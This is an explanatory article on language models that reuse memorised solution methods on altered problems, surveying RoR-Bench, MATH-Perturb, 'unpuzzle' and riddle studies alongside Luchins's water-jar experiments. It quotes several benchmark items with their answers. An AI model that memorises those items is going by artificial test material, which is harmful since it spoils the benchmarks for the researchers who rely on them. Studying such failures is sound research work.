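# When language models apply memorised solution methods to problems they no longer fit

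## What is it to memorise a method rather than an answer?

Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can learn a method for solving one type of problem and then use it on a problem that looks the same but that the method does not fit. Researchers study this error by pairing a well-known problem with a copy whose wording has been slightly changed. *Recitation over Reasoning* (Yan, Xu and colleagues, 2025) presents a collection of such pairs in Chinese, called RoR-Bench. One pair concerns two cars. They set off at the same moment from cities 300 km apart and drive towards each other, one at 60 km/h and the other at 70 km/h. The gap between them closes at 130 km/h, so they meet after 300/(60+70) = 30/13 hours, or about two hours and eighteen minutes.

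In the altered version, the cars drive away from each other. Everything else, including the question, stays the same, and the right answer is that they never meet. After *t* hours, the gap in the original problem is 300 − 130*t* km, which reaches zero at *t* = 30/13. In the altered problem it is 300 + 130*t* km, which only grows. Anyone who uses the original method gets 30/13 hours again, because the arithmetic is correct but the method no longer fits the problem. In Chinese, the two versions differ by a single character. OpenAI's model o1 got the altered version wrong in both Chinese and English translation. The English result is weaker evidence because "travel in the opposite directions" also describes two cars approaching each other.

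A solution procedure, or method, is a sequence of steps that solves a whole type of problem. The calculation 300/(60+70) is an instance of one, and the same steps work whatever the distances and speeds. A misapplied procedure is a learned method used on a problem whose conditions make the method invalid.

A language model is a program that takes in text and computes which word, or fragment of a word, is likely to come next. Its developers train it by running it over a huge amount of text and repeatedly adjusting its billions of internal numbers, called parameters, to improve its predictions. The program writes by adding a word, taking the lengthened text as its new input, and adding another. A model that can solve problems about cars meeting has learned the steps from worked examples and practice in training, without anyone typing in a rule.

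A reasoning model is a language model trained to write a long series of intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before it answers. o1 is an early reasoning model. An in-context example is a solved problem that the user places before the actual question in the prompt, which is the text the model receives. The example doesn't change the model's parameters, but it can change the answer because it is part of the text the model continues. A one-shot prompt contains one such example, and a zero-shot prompt contains none.

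### Text, answer, procedure

People who complain that a model has "just memorised" a problem may mean different things. One is that the model has memorised the text, which shows when it is given the first half of the problem as a textbook printed it and produces the second half word for word. A model can do this and still be unable to solve the problem.

The model may instead have memorised the answer, and give "30/13 hours" for anything resembling the two-cars problem. Changing the speeds exposes this, since the old answer is now wrong. But a model that has learned to divide the distance by the sum of the speeds can handle the change. Given cars at 50 and 70 km/h, it divides 300 by 120 and correctly gets two and a half hours. It goes wrong only when the cars are no longer driving towards each other.

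The table gives the answer to expect in each case.

| | Towards each other, 60 and 70 km/h | Towards each other, 50 and 70 km/h | Apart, 50 and 70 km/h |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memorised answer | 30/13 hours | 30/13 hours | 30/13 hours |
| Memorised procedure, applied without a check | 30/13 hours | 5/2 hours | 5/2 hours |
| Procedure applied only where it fits | 30/13 hours | 5/2 hours | They never meet |

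The last column changes the speeds as well as the direction so that a recalled answer and a misapplied procedure give different results. If the cars drive apart at the original 60 and 70 km/h, as they do in RoR-Bench, both give 30/13 hours, and one has to read the written steps to distinguish them.

Real models behave less neatly than the table implies. They make arithmetic mistakes and don't always give the same response twice. A model may also treat a strange condition as a typo and answer the problem it thinks the user meant, which looks the same as misapplying a method unless the chain of thought mentions the typo. So a wrong answer to an altered problem doesn't by itself show that the model misapplied a memorised method. The evidence is much stronger when the wrong answer is exactly the one the old method would give, and the same model has no trouble with the original problem or a version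 of it with new numbers.

### Two ways to change a problem

Huang, Guo and colleagues (2025) named the two kinds of change in *MATH-Perturb*, a study of altered competition problems. A simple perturbation, such as giving the cars new speeds, is an edit after which the original method still works. A hard perturbation, such as turning the cars round, is a small edit after which it no longer works. The two edits can look equally small on the page. The word "hard" is slightly misleading, because an edit can break the original method without making the problem more difficult. Huang and colleagues did want their hard perturbations to require more advanced mathematics than the originals, but a child who notices which way the cars are going can answer the altered version of the two-cars problem with no arithmetic.

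Earlier tests relied mostly on simple perturbations. Two of the best known date from 2024. For Functional MATH, Srivastava and colleagues took problems from MATH, a widely used collection of American high-school competition problems, and rewrote them by hand as templates so that a computer could fill in new numbers and compute the answers. GSM-Symbolic, by Mirzadeh and colleagues, used templates for school-level word problems. Both groups were worried about contamination, meaning that test problems and their answers had leaked into the training text and were inflating scores.

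Changing the numbers in a problem is a sound way to test whether a model relies on versions it has seen before. Huang and colleagues report that the Functional MATH team found relative drops in accuracy of 58% to 80% when the numbers changed, which suggests that the models of the day relied heavily on the particular versions they had seen. Huang and colleagues found no drops that large in the stronger models they tested a year later, and interpreted the difference as progress.

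Simple perturbations help guard against memorised answers, but they don't address misapplied procedures, because by definition they keep the old method valid. A model that checks whether the method fits and a model that never checks will write the same steps and reach the same correct result, as the middle column of the table shows, however many fresh versions they are given. A near-perfect score on such a test is what one would expect from a model that had memorised the procedure thoroughly and did nothing else. Yan and colleagues therefore told the people writing their altered problems not to change only the numbers, on the grounds that models already cope well with new figures.

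### The water jars

Psychologists had found the same error in people long before. In 1942 Abraham Luchins published a monograph on what he called mechanization in problem solving, built around a puzzle with three unmarked water jars, A, B and C. The solver has to measure out a given quantity by filling the jars and pouring from one into another. *Mind the Trap* (Greenberg, Reiner and Meiran, 2012) uses a version of the test and lists its problems in full. Two of them are enough to show how the test works.

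In the first, jars A, B and C hold 21, 127 and 3 units, and the goal is 100. Filling B and pouring from it into A once leaves 106 units, and pouring from it into C twice then leaves 100. The formula is B − A − 2C. A participant solves a run of problems with different numbers that all fit this formula, which makes them simple perturbations of one another in the terms used above. Some later problems also have a shortcut. With jars of 15, 39 and 3 and a goal of 18, the formula works (39 − 15 − 3 − 3), but so does 15 + 3.

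The participant then gets a problem where the formula fails. The jars hold 14, 39 and 8, and the goal is 6. B − A − 2C gives 39 − 14 − 8 − 8 = 9. The solution is A − C, or 14 − 8, which is easier than the earlier solutions.

Luchins tested thousands of people. Shulman (1951) reports in *On Some Factors Influencing Mechanization in Problem Solving* that in one of Luchins's groups, made up of college freshmen, 77% of the solutions to the first two problems with a short cut used the long formula. Bilalić, McLeod and Gobet recount in *The Mechanism of the Einstellung (Set) Effect* that many participants said the problem that the formula could not solve had no solution, while a control group who saw only that problem solved it quickly. Luchins called the mental set *Einstellung*, a German word, and the way a familiar method hinders the search for a better one has been known as the Einstellung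 effect ever since.

Using the long formula where a short cut exists wastes a little effort but still gives the right answer. The procedure is misapplied only when it is used on the problem that the long formula cannot solve. Crooks and McNeil (2009), in *Increased Practice with "Set" Problems Hinders Performance on the Water Jar Task*, measured both effects and found that the first appeared after much less practice. They gave 81 students 0, 1, 5, 10, 20 or 40 practice problems before the test. Without practice, 76% of the students took the short cut on both of the first two problems that offered one. After five practice problems 27% did, and after ten nobody did. Yet every student in those two practice groups solved the problem that only A − C can solve, so they dropped the habit when it stopped working. Fewer students solved that problem after heavy practice, with 75% succeeding after twenty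 practice problems and 43% after forty, compared with 95% after none.

The groups had only about fourteen students each, and the trend on that last problem only just reached statistical significance. Crooks and McNeil also marked answers to it only as right or wrong, so some failures may have had nothing to do with the formula. Still, the direction of the trend is clear enough, and it goes against Luchins's claim that the amount of practice beyond the first problem made no difference.

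Luchins found that people under time pressure stuck to the long method more, and Shulman cites an experiment by Milton Rokeach in which those with the least time to reflect were the most rigid. In 1950 Luchins and his wife Edith made the task more concrete by giving people real jars and water, but this did not help much.

Experienced people show the effect too. Bilalić and colleagues showed strong chess players a position with two winning lines, a famous five-move checkmate and a less familiar one in three moves, and asked for the shortest. All of them saw the famous one at once. Half of the International Masters, 18% of the Masters and none of the Candidate Masters found the shorter line. When the experimenters moved one piece so that the famous checkmate no longer worked, all of these players found the shorter line. In a further experiment with an eye tracker, Candidate Masters sincerely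 but wrongly reported that they were looking for alternatives, while their eyes kept returning to the squares that mattered for the solution they already had.

Reusing a known method is usually sensible. Bilalić and colleagues describe the Einstellung effect as the downside of a mechanism that normally serves people well, since without it they would have to treat every situation as new. The same holds for a language model. Most problems about two cars and two cities are about cars that meet, and a model that worked out relative motion from first principles each time would be slower and probably less accurate. Errors arise because adding the speeds is valid only if the cars are approaching each other, and the calculation has no step to check that they are.

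In the jar puzzle, participants can check their answer against the goal. A participant who applies the formula gets 9, sees that the goal is 6, and knows that something is wrong even without finding the solution. The two-cars problem has no such check. Thirty thirteenths of an hour is a plausible time for a drive of that length, so the only way to discover the mistake is to reread which way the cars were going.

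## What happens when a competition problem is changed so that its usual method fails?

The altered two-cars problem can be solved by careful reading, without any mathematics. To see whether models make the same mistake on harder problems, Huang and colleagues used level 5 of MATH, the most difficult of its five levels. The best reasoning models already solved more than 90% of the whole collection, so testing them on the easier levels would have revealed little. The researchers wrote two new versions of each problem, one with a simple perturbation and one with a hard perturbation. After discarding the edits that failed their quality checks, they had 279 problems, each in its original form and two altered versions. Algebra has the most problems (79) and geometry the fewest (21).

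Twelve PhD students with strong backgrounds in mathematics edited the problems. They had to change as little of the wording as possible, so that each modified problem would still look like the original. They also had to change the answer in both the simple and hard versions, so that a model reciting the original answer would always be wrong. Another student then checked each new answer independently. Finally, the team reviewed every problem on which OpenAI's small reasoning model o1-mini disagreed with the answer key, and found the key right each time. This last check would miss any wrong answer in the key that o1-mini also gave, but there are unlikely to be many of those.

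Most of the simple edits only change a number. The hard edits are more varied. Raising the degree of a polynomial can stop it from factorising neatly, using a much larger number can make trial and error impractical, and dropping a condition can remove the symmetry that made a short solution possible.

One problem originally asks for the range of y = (x² + 3x + 2)/(x + 1), the set of values y can take. The numerator factorises as (x + 1)(x + 2), so the fraction simplifies to y = x + 2, except at x = −1, where the denominator is zero. The function therefore takes every value except 1. The simple version changes the denominator to x + 2. The same method then gives y = x + 1, except at x = −2, so the missing value is −1.

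The hard version has x as its denominator, and nothing cancels. The function becomes y = x + 3 + 2/x, which never falls below 3 + 2√2 (about 5.83) when x is positive and never rises above 3 − 2√2 (about 0.17) when x is negative. A whole stretch of values is missing, and finding its ends takes an inequality or some calculus. GPT-4o handled this version like the other two. It noted that x cannot be 0 and answered that y takes every value except 0, although y is 0 when x = −1. This is a misapplied procedure in its plainest form. (The figure in which Huang and colleagues present the example has a slip of its own: for the two easier versions it gives the forbidden value of x where the missing value of y should be.)

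### The scores

Huang and colleagues gave all three sets to 18 models released in 2024 or earlier. The prompts were zero-shot. The models had to reason in words and could not run code, because a short search program would have solved many of the problems. Each score below is the percentage of the 279 problems that the model got right.

| Model | Original | Simple perturbation | Hard perturbation |
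|---|---|---|---|
| o1-mini (OpenAI, reasoning model) | 94.27 | 94.98 | 78.49 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking (Google, reasoning model) | 92.47 | 91.04 | 78.14 |
| GPT-4o (OpenAI) | 67.03 | 62.01 | 39.43 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (Anthropic) | 64.52 | 58.42 | 38.71 |
| Llama 3.1 8B (Meta, small open model) | 36.56 | 31.54 | 10.04 |

All 18 models scored lower on the hard set than on the original problems. With 279 problems, chance could move a score near 78% by about five points either way, so the drops in the table are far too large to be due to chance. Only one problem separates the top two models on the hard set, so their order there is not meaningful.

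In their abstract, Huang and colleagues report drops of 16.49 points for o1-mini and 12.9 for Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking, both measured from the simple set. Measured from the original problems, the drops are 15.78 and 14.33 points, which makes the two models look much more alike. There is a good case for using the simple set as the baseline, because a model may have seen the exact wording of an original in training but probably hasn't seen the simple version. But comparing the abstract's figures with drops from other studies requires knowing which baseline those studies used.

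Measuring the drop in points also understates the decline of weaker models, because their original scores were lower. On the hard set, o1-mini scores about a sixth lower than on the original problems, GPT-4o two fifths lower, and Llama 3.1 8B nearly three quarters lower.

MATH comes with an official split into training problems, which developers may use to teach a model, and test problems, which they are supposed to leave alone. Of the 279 originals, 164 come from the training part and 115 from the test part. An older model called MetaMath-13B got 32% of the training originals right and only 5% of the test originals. On the simple versions of those same training problems it managed 7%. That is what memorising particular problems looks like, and a change of numbers was enough to expose it. o1-mini shows nothing of the kind. It did about equally well on both parts of the originals, and on the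 hard versions it scored 79% where the original came from the training part and 77% where it came from the test part. Whatever went wrong for o1-mini on the hard set, it had little to do with whether the original was an official training problem. (The split is leakier than it sounds, since the test problems have been public for years and a model may have read them too.)

### Two wrong answers up close

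Ten people sit at a round table, and three of them, picked at random, give a presentation. How likely is it that the three are in consecutive seats? There are 120 ways to pick three people out of ten. Ten of these are sets of three neighbours, one for each choice of the person in the middle, so the probability is 10/120, or 1/12.

In the hard version, the three people present in a fixed order, and the task is to find the probability that the first presenter sits next to the second and the second next to the third. Three seats in a row are no longer enough, because the second presenter must be in the middle. There are 10 × 9 × 8 = 720 ordered ways to pick the presenters. Any of the ten people could present second, and their two neighbours could present first and third in either order, which makes 20 favourable cases. The probability is 20/720, or 1/36.

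Claude 3.5 Sonnet restated both conditions correctly, then concluded that all three people must sit together and followed the original solution to 1/12. The three people do have to sit together, but this conclusion leaves out the requirement that the edit added.

Huang and colleagues ran this problem 20 times and found a pass rate of 50%. They attributed 30% of the mistakes, or three out of ten, to the model reverting to the original problem. So the error they chose to illustrate memorisation appeared in three of the 20 attempts. A model could also reach 1/12 without having seen the original problem, by mistaking a necessary condition for a sufficient one, as people often do.

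The other example uses the symbol ⌊x⌋, which means x rounded down to a whole number. The original problem asks for every integer n with ⌊n²/4⌋ − ⌊n/2⌋² = 2. When n is even, the left side is 0. When n is odd, it equals 2m + 1 for some integer m. Then n²/4 is m² + m + 1/4, which rounds down to m² + m, and ⌊n/2⌋² is m², so the left side is m. This means m = 2, so the only solution is n = 5.

The hard version replaces 4 and 2 with 9 and 3, and asks only for the smallest n. Splitting the integers into even and odd no longer helps. The solver has to look at remainders on division by 3 instead, writing n as 3k + r:

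- If r = 0, the left side is 0.
- If r = 1, the left side is 2k/3 + 1/9 rounded down. This equals 2 when k is 3 or 4, which gives n = 10 and n = 13.
- If r = 2, the left side is 4k/3 + 4/9 rounded down. This is 1 when k = 1 and 3 when k = 2, so it skips 2.

The solutions are 10 and 13, and the smallest is 10. o1-mini found both but gave "10 and 13" as its final answer. It answered correctly in 15 of 20 attempts and made this mistake in the other five.

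Huang and colleagues describe this as memorising the desired outcome of the original problem, which may well be right. o1-mini dropped the even-and-odd argument and correctly worked out the cases that the new equation needs, but it kept the original question, "find all". It didn't misapply a procedure, and a human marker might have given it most of the credit. This matters for the error counts below, because Huang and colleagues' category of memorisation includes both this kind of mistake and misapplied procedures.

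The pass rates also show that both models solved the modified problem in at least half of their attempts. A table of scores cannot show this, because a model that fails a problem once may never solve it, or may solve it three times out of four.

### How many of the errors come from memory?

To look for causes, Huang and colleagues concentrated on problems where a model failed the hard version but had solved the original, the simple version or both. They could then compare the wrong solution with a correct one to see where it went wrong. Such problems make up between 20% and 47% of the 279, depending on the model. Of the 60 hard versions that o1-mini got wrong, 56 were of this kind, as were 115 of the 171 that Claude 3.5 Sonnet got wrong.

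Claude 3.5 Sonnet also showed the opposite pattern, solving 20 hard versions of problems whose two easier versions it failed. Huang and colleagues attribute this to annotators' judgments of difficulty, which don't always match what is difficult for models. Luck must also play some part if a model can have a 50% pass rate on a problem.

Many of the failures were of kinds common to any difficult problem, such as arithmetic slips, unjustified claims, forgotten cases and gaps in knowledge. The weaker models made more of these. In other failures, the model kept an assumption from the original problem that the edit had removed, or used the original technique without checking whether it still applied. To estimate how common this was in the larger models, Huang and colleagues examined 20 errors each from o1-mini and Claude 3.5 Sonnet by hand. They attributed eight of o1-mini's errors (40%) and five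 of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's (25%) to memorisation.

Samples of 20 are too small to estimate these shares precisely. The 95% interval runs from about 22% to 61% for o1-mini and from about 11% to 47% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so the true shares could easily be equal or even reversed. Sorting the errors also takes judgement, as the round-table answer shows, and Huang and colleagues don't report that a second person sorted the same cases.

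They forecast that memorisation will be the next bottleneck for reasoning models, arguing that stronger models make fewer general mistakes, so memorisation accounts for a larger share of the errors that remain. The larger share is plausible, though the two samples are too small to establish it, but it doesn't imply that stronger models misapply what they have learned more often. If the hand-counted shares hold for all the failures in question, o1-mini made about 22 errors of this kind (40% of 56) and Claude 3.5 Sonnet about 29 (25% of 115). The stronger model would then have made roughly as many memorisation errors as the weaker one, or slightly fewer, and far fewer errors of other kinds.

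Huang and colleagues also used a check that requires no judgement, counting how often a model's wrong answer to a modified problem was the correct answer to the original. On the hard set, this happened in 9 of o1-mini's 60 errors, 10 of Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking's 61, and 13 of the 92 made by Gemini 2.0 Flash, Google's faster model without the long chain of thought. For every other model, the share was less than 10%. On the simple set, none of o1-mini's 14 errors repeated the original answer.

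They then compared the full text of these responses with the same model's response to the original problem. The two were identical in only one case, from Google's small Gemma 2 9B. Even the most similar pair from o1-mini differed by more than half the length of the original response. So the models were not reciting stored solutions, and recalled answers can explain at most about a sixth of any model's errors on the hard set.

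Counting how often a model repeats the original answer can miss misapplied methods, because an old method applied to new numbers usually gives a new wrong answer. It would miss GPT-4o's error on the hard range problem, for example, which came from using the old method. The nine repeated answers from o1-mini were also not necessarily recalled, since the old steps lead to the original answer in problems like the round-table one.

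### Models from 2025

All of these results come from models that are now at least about two years old. More recent scores exist for some open models, which anyone can download and run. In *Seirênes*, Zhang, Qiu and colleagues (2026) tested Qwen3-4B-Instruct, a very small 2025 model with four billion parameters. It scored 93.9% on the simple set, close to o1-mini, and 73.9% on the hard set, slightly ahead of o1-preview, OpenAI's first public reasoning model. The difference between the two sets is still 20 points. Training the model to solve problems despite misleading hints raised its scores to 97.4% and 79.1%, but only reduced the difference to about 18 points.

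*Do Instruction-Tuned Models Always Perform Better Than Base Models?* (Munjal, Christophe and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar difference for a much larger model. Kimi-K2, an open Chinese model with about a trillion parameters, scored 94.2% on Math-500, a standard selection of 500 problems from MATH, and 76.3% on the hard set. This comparison is looser because Math-500 includes problems from every level, so the baseline is easier than the level-5 originals that Huang and colleagues used.

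Munjal and colleagues' result is even harder to interpret because of how they counted successes. They gave each model 20 attempts at each problem and counted it as solved if any attempt was right. A model that lapsed only occasionally, as o1-mini did with the floor equation, would almost never fail all 20 attempts, yet Kimi-K2 failed 66 of the 279 problems. Those problems may have been too hard for it, or it may have returned to the wrong method every time. But o1-mini, an older and smaller model, did slightly better with one attempt per problem, so faulty marking is a likely explanation. Munjal and colleagues found that their usual grading program was sensitive to how a model typed its answer. Marking the same answers with a different program lowered Kimi-K2's score on Math-500 from 94.2% to 88.6%. Answers on the hard set include intervals with square roots, which can be written in many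 ways.

The Qwen3-4B results are the cleaner evidence because one study tested the model on both the simple and the hard sets. They show that a large difference between the two sets persisted after the models of 2024. But a four-billion-parameter model is a poor guide to how the leading models of late 2026 would do.

### Is the hard set simply harder?

The hard versions are also meant to need more advanced mathematics, so even a model that never misapplied a memorised method would score lower on them. Huang and colleagues take the lower scores as a sign that the hard set is more difficult, and in their abstract they report the same drops just before raising the concern about memorisation. The drop alone doesn't show whether the models misapplied memorised methods or found the mathematics harder.

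Later work has mostly treated the hard set as simply more difficult. *Beyond Normalization* (2026) uses the pairs to test a method of predicting how often a small mathematics model will solve a problem, and in most pairs the prediction was lower for the hard version. This is consistent with the objection but doesn't prove it, since a model that kept misapplying old methods would also get lower predictions. *RIDE* (2025) describes a way of rewriting mathematics problems to make them harder, and the rewritten problems lowered the scores of strong reasoning models, including GPT-5. Extra difficulty is therefore enough to lower scores, even when the changes aren't designed to make the usual method fail.

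The hand count gives a rough estimate of how much of the drop is due to memorisation. o1-mini got 14 simple versions and 60 hard ones wrong, a difference of 46. If about 22 of its failures on the hard set came from memorisation, they would account for roughly half of that difference. Because the sample is small, the share could be anywhere from a quarter to three quarters. The same calculation for Claude 3.5 Sonnet also gives about half, with a wider range.

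Even this estimate assumes that each error has one cause. Huang and colleagues note that memorisation often comes coupled with other mistakes. A model that has not learned the inequality needed for the hard range problem has nothing better to try than the cancellation trick. Its written solution will often look the same as that of a model that has learned the inequality but fails to recognise that the trick no longer fits.

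The edits labelled hard also vary in whether they make the original method fail. In one problem, 23 people at a party each shake hands with at least two others, and the task is to find the smallest possible number of handshakes. The original method gives 23 × 2/2 = 23. The hard version changes "two" to "three", so the same method gives 34.5, and the correct answer is 35. The old method fails, but the new problem is barely more difficult, and the fractional result is a sign that something needs attention. Another problem doubles a number, subtracts 13.7, and asks for the smallest integer that makes the result greater than 125.28. The hard version triples the number and asks for the smallest even integer. The original method still works, with one more condition to apply at the end. A model that answers 47 instead of 48 has missed that condition, but its method was valid.

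Huang and colleagues could have measured how much harder the modified problems are by giving the original and modified problems to people who had never seen the originals, but they report no such test. Without one, the more convincing evidence for misapplied procedures is in the models' solutions, where GPT-4o's hole at x = 0 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet's 1/12 closely follow the original method. A cleaner experiment would use a similarly small edit to make the problem easier than the original, so that a lack of mathematical ability could not explain why a model still failed.

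## Do models still fail when the change makes the problem easier?

If a model solves a famous puzzle but fails an easier version, it can't be failing for lack of advanced mathematics. But it may have only recalled the original's solution and be unable to reason through either version. To rule this out, an experimenter also has to show that the model can follow the easy logic when the wording doesn't resemble the famous puzzle.

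Malek, Ge and colleagues (2025), in *Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks*, ran both tests. They collected 97 well-known logic and mathematics puzzles from the internet and made "unpuzzles" by editing each one by hand, changing as little as possible, until the answer was obvious. In one of the originals, a hundred people walk past a hundred closed lockers. The first opens every locker, the second closes every second one, the third changes the state of every third one, and so on. This leaves 10 open. In the unpuzzle, only the first two people walk past, which leaves 50 open. Google's Gemini answered 10 to both puzzles.

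### The chameleons

Another puzzle has 13 purple, 15 yellow and 17 maroon chameleons on an island. Whenever two of different colours meet, both turn the third colour. Can all of them end up the same colour?

They can't, and the proof uses an invariant, a quantity that no meeting can change. Let P be the number of purple chameleons, Y the number of yellow ones, and S = P + 2Y. The invariant is the remainder when S is divided by 3.

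- If purple meets yellow, P and Y both fall by 1, so S falls by 3.
- If yellow meets maroon, P rises by 2 and Y falls by 1, so S stays the same.
- If purple meets maroon, P falls by 1 and Y rises by 2, so S rises by 3.

The remainder therefore never changes. At the start, S is 13 + 30 = 43, which leaves a remainder of 1. If all 45 chameleons were the same colour, S would be 45 (purple), 90 (yellow) or 0 (maroon), all of which leave a remainder of 0.

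The unpuzzle changes only the number of purple chameleons, from 13 to 15. Each purple chameleon can now meet a yellow one, and after 15 meetings all 47 chameleons are maroon.

o1 answered yes, but it never mentioned pairing them off. It defined S, found that it starts at 45 with a remainder of 0, and worked out that 47 chameleons of one colour would leave a remainder of 2 if purple, 1 if yellow and 0 if maroon. From this it concluded that they can all turn maroon. The arithmetic is right, but an invariant can only rule outcomes out. A matching remainder doesn't show that any series of meetings leads to 47 maroon chameleons. o1 reached the correct answer with a method that no longer proves anything. Gemini 1.5 Pro also tried remainders, took the remainder of 47 to be 1 when it is 2, ruled out all three colours and answered no, as in the original.

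### Scores on the puzzles and unpuzzles

Four people marked the answers by hand. The table gives the percentage of the 97 that seven of the ten models got right.

| Model | Original puzzle | Unpuzzle | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 (OpenAI, reasoning model) | 87.6 | 74.2 | 13.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (Google, reasoning model) | 93.8 | 62.9 | 30.9 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (open Chinese reasoning model) | 87.6 | 59.8 | 27.8 |
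| o1 (OpenAI, reasoning model) | 86.7 | 59.8 | 26.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet (Anthropic, long reasoning off) | 77.3 | 48.5 | 28.8 |
| GPT-4o (OpenAI) | 75.3 | 19.6 | 55.7 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro (Google) | 79.4 | 17.5 | 61.9 |

All ten did worse on the easy versions. (In the text of their paper, Malek and colleagues put the differences at 9.1 points for o3 and 54 for Gemini 1.5 Pro, which doesn't agree with the scores in their own table.)

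These scores presumably overstate how often models fail on easy edits in general. The people writing the unpuzzles were told to try each draft on large models and revise it if the models got it right, so the collection consists of edits that some model had already failed.

Malek and colleagues also checked the solutions for what they call context corruption, which is wrong or superfluous material carried over from the original puzzle or its solution. o1's use of the invariant counts as context corruption, even though its answer was right. They found it in 80 of Gemini 1.5 Pro's 97 solutions, 76 of GPT-4o's, 38 of o1's and 34 of Gemini 2.5 Pro's. They left out o3 and DeepSeek-R1, which often gave only a final answer.

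In six of its 38 cases, o1 still reached the right answer. In another 22, it answered wrongly and reproduced the original solution almost exactly, which Malek and colleagues call delirium. The remaining ten were wrong in less extreme ways.

One of the 22 is o1's answer to an altered version of the Linda problem, a classic from the psychology of judgement. The original describes a politically active philosophy graduate and asks whether she is more likely to be (A) a bank teller or (B) a bank teller who is active in the feminist movement. The answer is A, because B adds a condition to A. The unpuzzle states that Linda is active in the feminist movement and reduces B to that claim alone, so B is certain to be true. o1 quoted the original two options, explained that an extra condition can't make an event more likely, and chose A.

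o1 got 39 unpuzzles wrong in all, and 32 of those answers, about four fifths, contained material from the original. For the eight models the share runs from 73% to 91%. That is well above the shares that Huang and colleagues put down to memorisation, as one would expect, because a problem with no difficulty left in it offers few other ways to go wrong. The categories also differ. Context corruption includes any leftover from the original, such as a recalled answer or an assumption, so it covers more than misapplied procedures.

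### The same logic in new words

For the second test, Malek and colleagues took the 64 unpuzzles whose answer is a number or a choice from a short list. They had o1 or a Gemini model rewrite each one with a new setting but the same logic and answer, then checked the results and corrected some. The chameleon puzzle, for example, became one about 31 Spurs fans, 31 Arsenal fans and 49 Chelsea fans. When fans of two different teams meet, both switch to the third team. If each Spurs fan meets a different Arsenal fan, everyone ends up supporting Chelsea.

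All nine models in this test did better on the reworded versions than on the unpuzzles. The smallest gain was o3's, from 75% to 80%, and the largest was GPT-4o's, from 33% to 52%. o1 went from 50% to 59%. A gain of five or ten points on 64 problems could be luck for any one model, but luck is much less likely to explain gains in all nine, even given that they answered the same problems.

This comparison gives the strongest evidence so far that familiar wording causes the failure. An unpuzzle and its rewording require the same reasoning and have the same answer, so neither difficulty nor a missing skill can explain why a model would do better on one of them. They differ mainly in how closely the text resembles a puzzle that probably appeared many times in the model's training data.

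The size of the effect is less certain because of how Malek and colleagues chose the problems. They kept an unpuzzle if large models failed it, and they kept a rewording only if the model that wrote it could answer it. Some unpuzzles will have been kept because a model happened to fail on that attempt, and some rewordings because a model happened to succeed, so a small difference would appear even if the wording had no effect. This selection can't easily explain the whole difference, since GPT-4o did none of the rewriting and gained the most.

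Familiar wording also can't be the whole cause, because o1 still got 41% of the reworded problems wrong. Some of these may still be too close to the famous puzzle, and others may be confusing. For example, a version about football fans who convert in pairs is still recognisably the chameleon puzzle. On these 64 problems, o3 did no worse on the unpuzzles (75%) than on the originals (73%), so making the problems easier hardly hurt the strongest model. But the scores on the 64 don't fit those on the full collection. Gemini 2.5 Pro missed only six of the 97 originals but about 18 of the 64 here, so either the marking or the answers must have been different.

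In *The Riddle Riddle*, Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues (2026) found a more direct link with memory. They edited 30 popular riddles to remove the trick. In one riddle, a cowboy rides into town on Friday, stays three days and leaves on Friday, which is possible because Friday is his horse. In the edited version he leaves on Monday, so counting the days is enough to explain it. Nine models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, answered without a long chain of thought and averaged 84.9% on the original riddles and 50.7% on the edited ones. In nine out of ten wrong answers to the edited riddles, the model had come up with a trick.

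Fascendini and colleagues then gave each model the first 40% of each real riddle and asked it to continue word for word. The more accurately a model could recite a riddle, the more likely it was to solve that riddle and the less likely to solve the edited copy. Difficulty doesn't predict this reversal. The result is a correlation, and widely copied riddles may differ from obscure ones in other ways, but it is what one would expect if the model's memory of the real riddle interfered with solving the edited copy.

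### RoR-Bench

RoR-Bench, the source of the two-cars problem, is larger than either collection, with 158 pairs of text problems in Chinese, mostly at elementary-school level. Seventeen people gathered the originals from brain-teaser blogs and children's puzzle collections. They altered each one so that it needed a completely different idea, had only one reasonable answer and still looked much like the original. Six moderators checked the pairs. The altered problems don't require more advanced mathematics than the originals, but they aren't always easier.

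In one pair, a boat that travels at 15 km/h in still water sails downstream from A to B for 8 hours on a 3 km/h current, and the model must find how long the return trip takes. The boat covers 18 × 8 = 144 km downstream, so returning at 12 km/h takes 12 hours. In the altered version, the boat drifts from A to B, so only the current moves it. The distance is then 3 × 8 = 24 km, and the return takes 2 hours. o1 answered 12 hours to this version. It made the same kind of mistake when Yan and colleagues wrote "floating" instead of "drifting", but noticed the change when they used both words together.

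Each model answered every problem five times, and GPT-4o compared the answers with the answer key. o1 averaged 86.08% on the original problems and 29.87% on the altered ones. DeepSeek-R1 fell from 86.46% to 22.66%. The average drop across all the models was 52 percentage points.

Models score high on the originals partly because Yan and colleagues chose problems that leading models could already solve. But their rules for writing the altered versions had no step for discarding those that models got right, so selection explains less of the low scores on these versions than of those on the unpuzzles. Using a model as the judge is also risky. Yan and colleagues had to tell GPT-4o firmly not to question the answer key, because otherwise it would dispute the altered problem instead of marking the answer.

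The failures were also consistent. o1 got 57% of the altered problems wrong in all five attempts. The lapses in the round-table and floor-equation problems were much less frequent.

A further 57 pairs use pictures, many of them famous optical illusions. GPT-4.5's score fell from 91% on the originals to 18% on the altered versions, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet's fell from 63% to 38%. Yan and colleagues noticed that GPT-4.5, GPT-4o and o1 named the illusion in their answers much more often than the Claude models did. Those three also had the highest scores on the originals and the lowest on the altered versions, which suggests that recognising a famous image helped them on the originals but hurt them when the picture had been changed.

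### Problems with no solution

Thirty-two of the altered text problems can't be solved, such as finding the ball of a different weight with an inaccurate balance, or working out which way an electric locomotive's smoke blows on a windy day. The correct response is to point out that there is no answer, but every model did this less than 15% of the time. The rate was 13.75% for o1 and 3.13% for DeepSeek-R1.

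These items lower the overall scores only slightly. Without them, o1 would have scored about 34% on the altered problems and DeepSeek-R1 about 28%, so the models also did badly on the altered problems that have ordinary answers.

A model may fail on an unsolvable problem because it applies the old method or because it has learned to answer every question, so these problems test something slightly different from the misuse of a method. Textbook exercises nearly always have a solution, so models get little practice during training in saying that there isn't one.

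### Is the model correcting a typo?

A serious objection to these tests is that a model may mistake an odd condition for a typo. If someone asks when two cars driving away from each other will meet, it is reasonable to suspect a mistake in the question, but the test marks the model wrong for correcting it.

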